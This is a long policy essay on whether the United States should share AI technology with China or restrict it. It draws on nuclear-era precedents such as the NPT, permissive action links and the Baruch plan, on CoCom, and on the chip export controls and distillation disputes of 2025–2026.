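Governments have the most experience of this problem with nuclear power. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American study of international control, concluded that building atomic weapons took the same industry and technology as peaceful uses of the atom. The United States at first kept the knowledge largely to itself. President Eisenhower changed course with his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, and American suppliers then provided research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which he had proposed in the speech, began work in 1957.

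The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this exchange a general rule. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Stafford and Trager treat the civilian help as the central part of the bargain. A June 2026 CNAS report instead treats the promise of disarmament as central, and expects growing nuclear arsenals to strain the treaty further.

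Nuclear weapons have spread less than was feared, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the civilian help provided under the treaty. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers within a decade. Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 countries could build a bomb, but only nine have done so. They think civilian help was an important reason why Egypt did not develop nuclear weapons and Ukraine did not keep the ones it had inherited. But Ukraine also received security assurances, and many other countries had an American or Soviet ally to protect them, which may also explain their restraint. Statistical studies of the treaty's effect have reached varying results, according to a review on a CSIS website.

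Civilian help can also give a weapons programme cover. Power reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. Iran cited its treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology to justify acquiring enrichment plants. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

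### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Fuhrmann concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

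Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) links the spread of nuclear weapons to a narrower category, sensitive assistance, which means help with designing a bomb or with obtaining or making the nuclear material for one. France gave Israel such help from the late 1950s, with a secret reactor and a plutonium extraction plant. If only sensitive assistance is dangerous, a supplier can withhold a few critical technologies and share the rest, but if ordinary training is dangerous too, there may be little it can safely share.

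Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) challenged Fuhrmann's argument in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Any study of this kind has trouble separating cause from effect. A government that has already decided to build a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, so its agreements to receive them may result from the weapons programme.

Nicholas Miller tested a related claim, that nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons programmes. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts a country as having an energy programme once it has a power reactor in operation or under construction. Seventeen countries sought the bomb between 1954 and 2009:

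| Order of events | Countries |
|---|---|
| Energy programme first, then weapons programme | Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Pakistan |
| Weapons programme first, then energy programme | France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan |
| No energy programme while seeking the bomb | Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya, Syria |

Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never sought the bomb. So of the 33 countries that had not sought the bomb before their energy programmes began, five (about 15%) did so later. That figure alone can't show whether energy programmes make countries more likely to seek the bomb, because many countries without reactors were too poor to attempt one. Miller therefore also compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000, and found that those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that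 did seek them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

Miller gives two reasons. First, an energy programme attracts inspectors and foreign spies, who may notice a weapons programme alongside it. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to build a bomb. Iraq instead developed enrichment largely in secret, and by the Gulf War of 1990–91 it was probably only a few years from a basic weapon. Second, an energy programme gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Thirty-one countries had working programmes when Miller wrote, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on exports.

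Miller's results don't refute Fuhrmann's, because the two studies count different things. Canada gave India a research reactor, which counts as assistance in Fuhrmann's study but not as an energy programme in Miller's. Help could also raise the risk substantially even if most recipients never seek the bomb. If a country has a 0.5% chance each year of starting a weapons programme and civilian help doubles that chance, the chance over 20 years rises from about 10% to 18%, so more than four-fifths of recipients would still not have started one.

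The studies suggest that civilian nuclear help is safest when suppliers withhold the technology for making bomb material, inspect what they have provided and control the fuel. Suppliers took decades to establish those conditions. The United States began to demand inspections of all of a customer's nuclear facilities only in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 1992. Commercial interests also work against the conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, American agreements aim both to prevent proliferation and to promote an industry that increasingly depends on foreign customers. CNAS judges that the United States is losing its ability to use civilian nuclear sales to prevent proliferation.

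Rented AI has some of the same protections, since the supplier can see roughly how much computing a customer uses and can cut off access, but a model that anyone can download has none of them. China would also be a very different customer from most of the countries in these studies, because it already has nuclear weapons and military AI and depends much less on any foreign supplier than a country that imports all its reactor fuel.

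### The dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the kind of inspections that work for nuclear power would reveal too much about AI. In earlier research, they compared how easily observers could tell military from civilian versions of the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years. A warship looks different from a cargo ship, so a rival can count warships from a distance. Civilian and military nuclear technology look more alike, so inspectors have to go inside nuclear plants. States have allowed this because the plants are fairly separate from everything else.

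Outsiders find it hard to tell military uses of AI from civilian ones, and AI is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

A sharing agreement would be hard to verify for the same reason. Suppose the United States gave China a model for scheduling hospital supplies, on condition that the Chinese armed forces did not use it. The same model could also schedule ammunition deliveries. To check that the armed forces were not using it, American inspectors would have to look inside China's military supply system, which China would be unlikely to allow. If they inspected only the hospitals, they could confirm that the model was in civilian use, but not whether copies were being used elsewhere.

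Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make the civilian and military versions of other technologies harder to tell apart too. A warship that needs no crew could look just like a crewless cargo ship. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, and AI might cut the time for such conversions from months to hours. Some AI models already have both civilian and national security customers. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it had deployed Claude, which it also sells to businesses, in a top-secret setting to help the American nuclear weapons agency evaluate risks.

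Political choices can sometimes make military technology easier to tell apart from civilian technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s their armed forces had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while their space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. This made missiles much easier to recognise, though neither government intended that. With AI, military convenience seems to make the two harder to tell apart, because adapting a commercial model is usually cheaper than building a separate one.

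### A cartel to keep the two apart

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable. Its members might digitally watermark every military system, run such systems on special chips or isolated networks, and require each system to output explanations of its decisions that people can check. Auditors would confirm that these features were present and working. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to obtain advanced military AI from its members, much as customers of the Nuclear Suppliers Group must accept inspections.

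They doubt that the United States could impose such rules alone, since chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also be too narrow, because other countries have significant AI capabilities and private companies control much of the technology. Companies might join voluntarily to win government contracts, keep access to large markets or get government help with compliance costs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group itself began partly as an attempt to keep commercial competition fair.

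A watermark identifies only the systems that a state admits are military. China or the United States could leave it off a secret one. The rules might still make cheating harder, because a state with separate military chips and networks would have to keep a hidden system away from its own auditors and engineers. Vaynman and Volpe cite Iran, which had more trouble hiding its nuclear activities because it had already accepted inspections.

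They also say that for the cartel to work, cheating must bring only a small, short-lived advantage, the rules must not expose companies' secrets, and the first state to develop AGI must be unable to eliminate its rivals. People who expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage would say the last condition won't hold. A cartel therefore looks more promising for drones and missiles than for the systems that would give China the strongest motive for a preventive attack.

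A cartel would solve only part of the problem with sharing. Chinese engineers could study an American model that coordinates delivery drones and use what they learned to build a military system with its own chips and a proper watermark. The United States could recognise the result as a weapon but would still have helped to build it.

### Sharing a lock on a weapon

A leader might do better to share technology meant mainly to prevent accidents or unauthorised use. The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where an allied soldier or a rogue officer might otherwise have been able to use one.

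American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks like those on American warheads, because a warhead that a Soviet officer launched without permission would do as much damage as one launched on Moscow's orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech. Soviet officials could learn from such statements that the locks existed, what they were for and why the United States thought them worth the expense. The United States kept secret the codes, the circuits and how each lock fitted into its warhead. Those details could have helped someone bypass a lock, and might have revealed how the warheads worked.

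Sharing the idea of locks for nuclear weapons gave away little because it was simple enough for Soviet engineers to develop themselves. A lock also adds nothing to a warhead's range or explosive power. It still has some military value, since a government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons among more units, which makes them harder to destroy in a first strike. That may benefit both nuclear powers, because a state whose weapons would survive has less reason to fire them early.

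Some AI safety methods resemble these locks, and others would make an AI system more useful in war:

| Safety method | What it could add to military strength |
|---|---|
| Requiring two officers to approve a strike that an AI system recommends | Almost nothing, and it may slow the user down |
| Exchanging reports of accidents | Little, unless a report reveals how the system works |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Some, because a test of hacking skill also tells developers what to improve |
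| Training models to follow instructions reliably | A great deal, because armed forces need systems that do as they are told |

Training models to follow instructions began partly as safety research, but it also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI trained models on people's ratings of their answers. People preferred one of these models' answers to those of a model without this training that was more than 100 times larger.

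Safety and military usefulness overlap most in weapons. Suppose an AI system that selects targets for missiles is wrong 20% of the time, and a safety method reduces this to 5%. Far fewer missiles would hit civilians by mistake, but the share that hit the intended kind of target would also rise from 80% to 95%, which would help the attacker as much as having 19% more missiles. American officers could reasonably object to giving China that method, even though it would save lives.

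The exchange that Bessent described in November 2026 covers methods for testing models and for keeping them under human control. Testing methods are mostly safer to share. Control methods are harder to classify, because a rule about who may give an order prevents unauthorized use, as a nuclear lock does, but a technique that makes a model obey orders could improve almost any military system. The United States could share the general idea and withhold the details, as it did with nuclear locks, but this might help less with AI because training a system well depends on many small tricks, and Chinese engineers who knew only the general idea might not be able to reproduce the result.

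### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In late 2026 AI companies had to decide how much to share about a discovery that could help both defenders and attackers. On 2 December the NSA, which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, issued a joint statement with two other agencies. The agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in current use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

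The two companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of a discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Some other companies heard at least part of the story. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes the head of Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, saying the company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details.

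The companies warned everyone else, including China, and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. They said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

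A Chinese bank can adopt the stronger cryptographic standards without learning how to break the weaker ones, so sharing them helps a rival protect itself but gives it little help in attacking others. This was possible because a remedy already existed and rested on different mathematics. Sharing protection without aiding attack is often harder with ordinary software, where attackers can learn from a repair where the flaw was.

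The warning may still help a rival a little, because Chinese researchers can learn from it that there is something to find. The companies accept that others may find it anyway, since laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, though they appear to have continued it.

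China has reason to be uneasy about what it did not receive. Moving to stronger standards protects future messages but not those a foreign intelligence agency has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read later, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes American agencies as doing the same. Chinese officials know that the US government has been told about weaknesses they cannot examine, and they may suspect that it will use them to read old Chinese messages. CBS News also points out that thieves might steal any code-breaking methods from the AI companies. China could then obtain what the companies withheld, and the United States might not know.

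## Whether export controls slow a rival or speed its own industry

OpenAI and Anthropic can withhold a code-breaking method by not publishing it. Chips are harder to withhold because American companies make them to sell, and Chinese companies are eager to buy. The United States therefore relies on export controls. If the controls work, the American lead grows, and so does any fear it causes in Beijing. If they fail, they offend China without giving the United States a lead. The controls could also slow China for a few years while pushing it to build a chip industry that the United States cannot cut off.

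### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls in October 2022, restricting sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says they were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". Chip designers responded with products that fell just below the limits. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits and extended the controls to the overseas branches of Chinese companies, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

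Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then said in July that it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators, who suspected the chip had hidden security flaws, were discouraging companies from buying it.

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the more powerful H200 went much further. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's push for independence in chips while still withholding Nvidia's newest products. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, among other conditions, limited an exporter's shipments of a given chip to China to half the number it had shipped to American customers and required an independent American laboratory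 to test samples first.

Few of these chips seem to have reached China. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had arrived by May and very few by July. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. If each cost $25,000, that would be about 96,000 chips, or 11% of the number approved.

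Some members of Congress wanted stricter rules. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). WilmerHale describes another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's legal authority to rented computing power. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reports that in late November lawmakers were still urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act.

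The administration acted before Congress did. In November 2026, BIS issued the rule that restricts renting. American authorities were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, over possible diversion of chips to China.

The government had already been arguing about stricter controls. Treasury Secretary Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of holding them up, according to wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. The Commerce Department's BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule, so the scandal probably settled an existing dispute. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*), but the rule stayed in force. The same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

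The rule's limit on renting is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach the limit, far too few to train a leading model. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American buyers. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS could still grant it to many of them.

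### How much computing power China has

Huawei, which makes China's most powerful AI chips, planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest model in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The Commerce Department therefore approved more American chips for export in six months than Huawei planned to make of its best chip in a year.

Huawei put many of its chips in one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This suggests how far China is from matching the biggest American projects, though the ratio between the two countries' total computing power may be different.

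Chinese companies are short of computing power. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot could read to free chips for training. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, temporarily stopped taking new subscribers in July and apologised for limiting use in October. A popular product can cause shortages anywhere, so engineers' accounts are better evidence. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told The Wall Street Journal (in a report republished by Hindustan Times) that a lack of computing power had helped to slow their research repeatedly over the past year.

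China's shortage of computing power would matter in a war even if its models were as good as American ones. If both countries had a model that could find flaws in military networks, but the United States had ten times as much computing power to run it, the United States could search ten times as many systems at once. Controls might therefore preserve much of the American military advantage while doing little to widen the gap between the two countries' best models.

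### Smuggling, renting and distillation

China has several large computing clusters built with smuggled hardware, including advanced Nvidia Blackwell chips, but industry insiders say the clusters fall far short of demand. In one American criminal case, prosecutors allege that smugglers used hairdryers to remove serial-number labels from real servers, then stuck the labels on dummies.

The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, but they don't prove smuggling, because Chinese companies could have rented those chips abroad.

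Before the November rule, renting was the easier way to get American computing power. An opinion column in Hindustan Times argues that the United States allowed renting as a deliberate trade-off, because it drew Chinese business away from Chinese chipmakers and might have let the United States examine data passing through friendly countries. If so, the United States will lose some intelligence about its rival's progress under the rule, as well as some customers.

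Chinese companies can also learn from American models without having the chips that trained them. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found developers doing this in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Distillation can help a developer that is behind catch up cheaply, but it is much less useful for overtaking the model it imitates.

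American companies introduced the recent curbs on distillation themselves, starting before the Nvidia scandal. cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück* reports that Anthropic said in September it had recorded nearly 200 million requests to Claude linked to suspected distillation. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic blamed, credits its progress to a better model design. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company was now distilling Google's and Meta's models more because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to use. Blocking some models may therefore only shift distillation to other strong models that remain accessible.

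The safeguards still seem to have some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that they helped delay GLM-5.5, the next large model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Z.AI had planned to release it in November, but the limits on renting could delay it until 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation has an effect sooner than limiting computing power does, because developers use other models' answers mainly to refine a model they have already trained. Less computing power affects the initial training, so the damage may not show until the next generation of models.

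### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

The best recent estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed models that companies offer to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind. He measured general performance, using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) measures the gap only in cybersecurity. Its figure is more relevant to a general planning a cyberattack than Raschka's, which is more useful to a company buying an office assistant.

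Neither estimate directly measures the gap between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by Raschka's calculation, so China leads among models that anyone can download. Both estimates also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic used such models to find the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, so the American lead is probably more than three months when unreleased models are counted, unless Chinese laboratories are holding back equally strong ones.

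The gap may soon grow. Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose each new model is three months behind American models when it comes out, and American models improve steadily. Going from six months between releases to a year would then increase Moonshot's lag just before each release from nine months to 15, and its average lag from six months to nine.

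Chatham House expected controls on hardware to largely fail, partly because of smuggling and partly because it thinks AI progress now depends less on hardware. The small gap in general performance gives this some support, as does Z.AI's release of GLM-5.4 in late November. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-weight model match models about three times its size. Scarcity may be forcing Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently.

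But the small gap doesn't show that China can keep up without American chips, because its leading developers have been using them all along, some smuggled, some rented and some bought legally. The controls also don't explain the whole gap, since American companies had an earlier start and more money. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be a better test of whether China can keep up without American ones. DeepSeek has been training its next large model, V5, on Huawei chips, but Chinese developers still do most of this training on Nvidia's.

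### Would more sales have held Huawei back?

Huang and other supporters of sales argue that China will have less incentive to make good chips if it can buy them. Opponents reply that the Chinese government has already decided to make its own. While considering whether to allow H200 imports, Chinese regulators discussed requiring buyers to invest in domestic chips too. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told The Wall Street Journal that China intends to steal the technology, build it, or both.

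The opponents are probably right about the government, but Chinese companies kept using Nvidia chips for their most important models despite official encouragement to buy Chinese. They now have less choice, and The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese laboratories to depend increasingly on domestic chips. Once engineers have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they will have less reason to return to Nvidia's.

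For now, though, Huawei doesn't need more customers, because it can't make enough chips for the ones it has. Controls on chipmaking equipment are part of the reason, and China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. Losing access to Nvidia's chips can send more money and talent to Huawei and its suppliers, but they will need years to turn that into enough good chips.

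The November rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

The controls therefore seem likely to slow China for the next year or two and could speed up its chip industry later. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. The American advantage may be short-lived if it can; otherwise, China may have to wait for better chips while American models keep improving.

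### How China has responded

China has begun writing its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but could still serve foreign customers through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Even before the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

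The draft makes it harder for China to present itself only as a victim of other countries' secrecy. A country that is behind in AI overall can still be ahead in particular techniques, or want to hide its methods for working with fewer chips from the leader. Chinese companies could still share their models widely under the exemption for open-source releases.

Chinese officials describe American policy as an attempt to keep other countries down. In 2025 Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called AI "a common asset of mankind" (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*). After the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of economic coercion and of interfering in China's trade with other countries. He promised necessary measures to defend China's interests but did not specify them.

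American officials have mostly worried about economic retaliation. China processes most of the world's rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure* reports fears that tougher chip rules could lead Beijing to extend its restrictions on rare earth exports. Such restrictions give China a way to hurt the United States without using force, and may make a violent response less tempting.

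### What the West's embargo on the Soviet bloc achieved

The closest precedent for a long embargo on advanced technology is CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from around 1950 to 1994. Soviet computers fell years behind Western ones. In the late 1960s the Soviet government chose to copy IBM's System/360 design, and the copies reached users long after the original went on sale. CoCom made it harder to obtain Western computers and the equipment for making good chips. But central planning also held back the Soviet computer industry, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the embargo caused.

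The Soviet Union also got around the embargo. In the early 1980s Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence thousands of documents on the Soviet effort to steal Western technology. Around the same time, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Soviet submarines became quieter, although they had begun to do so before the equipment arrived, and Soviet spies had also learned how easily the US Navy could track the submarines.

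A rival can now improve its own AI model by training it on an American model's answers to millions of questions, a problem CoCom never faced. China is also far more closely tied to world trade than the Soviet Union was, and it has a much stronger electronics industry, so it should find an embargo easier to evade and eventually to outgrow. But AI changes so quickly that a one-year delay, which would have mattered little for most Soviet weapons, could mean missing a whole generation of models.

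### Do the controls change the risk of war?

All this evidence is about what China can build. Nobody seems to have measured whether chip controls make a war between the United States and China more or less likely, and it would be very hard to do. The two countries have stayed at peace since the controls began in October 2022, but that is weak evidence about the controls' effect. If the controls had doubled the yearly risk of war from 1% to 2%, the chance of four peaceful years would have fallen only from about 96% to 92%.

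CoCom lasted more than 40 years without a war between the superpowers, but both sides had nuclear weapons for nearly all of that time. Embargoes have also preceded attacks. The United States imposed one on Japan in 1941, before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

China's behaviour in November 2026 is slightly reassuring. Xi and Trump reached their agreement on military AI in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect, so the rule evidently didn't make diplomacy impossible. But the leaders had already planned the meeting, and Chinese companies had hardly begun to feel the rule's effects.

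The Hindustan Times column suggests that the real danger may come when China and Russia realise how quickly they are falling behind. Fear of falling behind is a familiar motive for preventive war, and effective export controls could strengthen it. However, the motive depends on what China expects. If Chinese leaders think Huawei will end the shortage by 2030, they have a reason to wait, even if the next few years are painful. The motive could then shift to American leaders, whose advantage would be shrinking.

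## What past monopolies, transfers and embargoes led to

The United States has held a shrinking lead in military technology before. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and its leaders knew the Soviet Union was trying to build one. Some American officials wanted to hand the technology to an international agency, and others wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could retaliate. The United States did neither, and the two countries did not go to war.

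### Plans to give up the atomic monopoly

Some American officials doubted from the start that the United States could keep the bomb to itself. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They advised sharing the science with every country and keeping only manufacturing and military details secret (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued that trying to hide scientific facts would only encourage the Soviet Union to build a bomb in secret (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

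The most detailed plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely wrote. A United Nations agency would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, because Oppenheimer and his colleagues didn't think inspectors could police plants that governments owned. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have much of a head start if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs in stages, but the report set no date for it to stop making bombs.

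President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch toughened it by adding certain punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States would learn where the Soviet uranium was before giving up anything. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

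Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Governments would destroy their bombs within three months, and only then discuss how to make sure nobody built more. The United States refused because it had sent most of its army home and relied on the bomb to deter an invasion of Western Europe. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

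The evidence is mixed on whether a fairer plan would have worked. Summerscales says that Moscow was cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. A former adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), recalled that the Soviet Union made a proposal in 1947 much like the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which he approved a call for international inspections, but cautions that he may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue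 its own policies without outside interference.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy probably would not have saved the talks. Any inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers. Inspections of Chinese data centres would pose less of this risk, because satellites can already find the buildings. But Baruch's order of steps would be as unattractive to Beijing as it was to Moscow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a study that concludes from the case that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Amodei hopes to negotiate AI rules from a position of strength, which would raise the same suspicion.

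While the diplomats argued, the United States was already sharing some of its knowledge by accident. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, its official account of how it built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, supported publication to justify the expense and define what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police translated the report and printed 30,000 copies. Groves then noticed a reference to an unexpected "poisoning" of the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford and removed it from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions and found the missing passage.

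### Why the United States did not attack

In June 1946 Truman wrote a private note about building up a stock of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. The note was hardly a plan, but several air force generals seriously favoured preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one. In 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini recommended broadening the American definition of aggression so that the country could strike an enemy preparing an atomic attack. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), the Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed those paragraphs for the president's attention and left the decision to him. Preventive war never became official policy, and historians give three different reasons.

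One explanation for why the United States didn't start a preventive war against the Soviet Union is that the losses would have been too great. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later, and it didn't know where most of the Soviet nuclear plants were. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. A 1949 military study estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more determined to fight. But the United States greatly strengthened its forces in just two years after 1950, and it could have done so in 1946 if it had wanted to be ready for a preventive war.

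Other historians stress morality. Many Americans believed that a democracy should not strike first, especially not if it would kill millions of civilians. When General Orvil Anderson publicly recommended preventive war in 1950, the Air Force removed him as head of its war college. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile is wary of the memoirs as evidence because he thinks Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s.

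Bas and Coe suggest that the United States also thought it had plenty of time. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), US intelligence analysts in October 1946 expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

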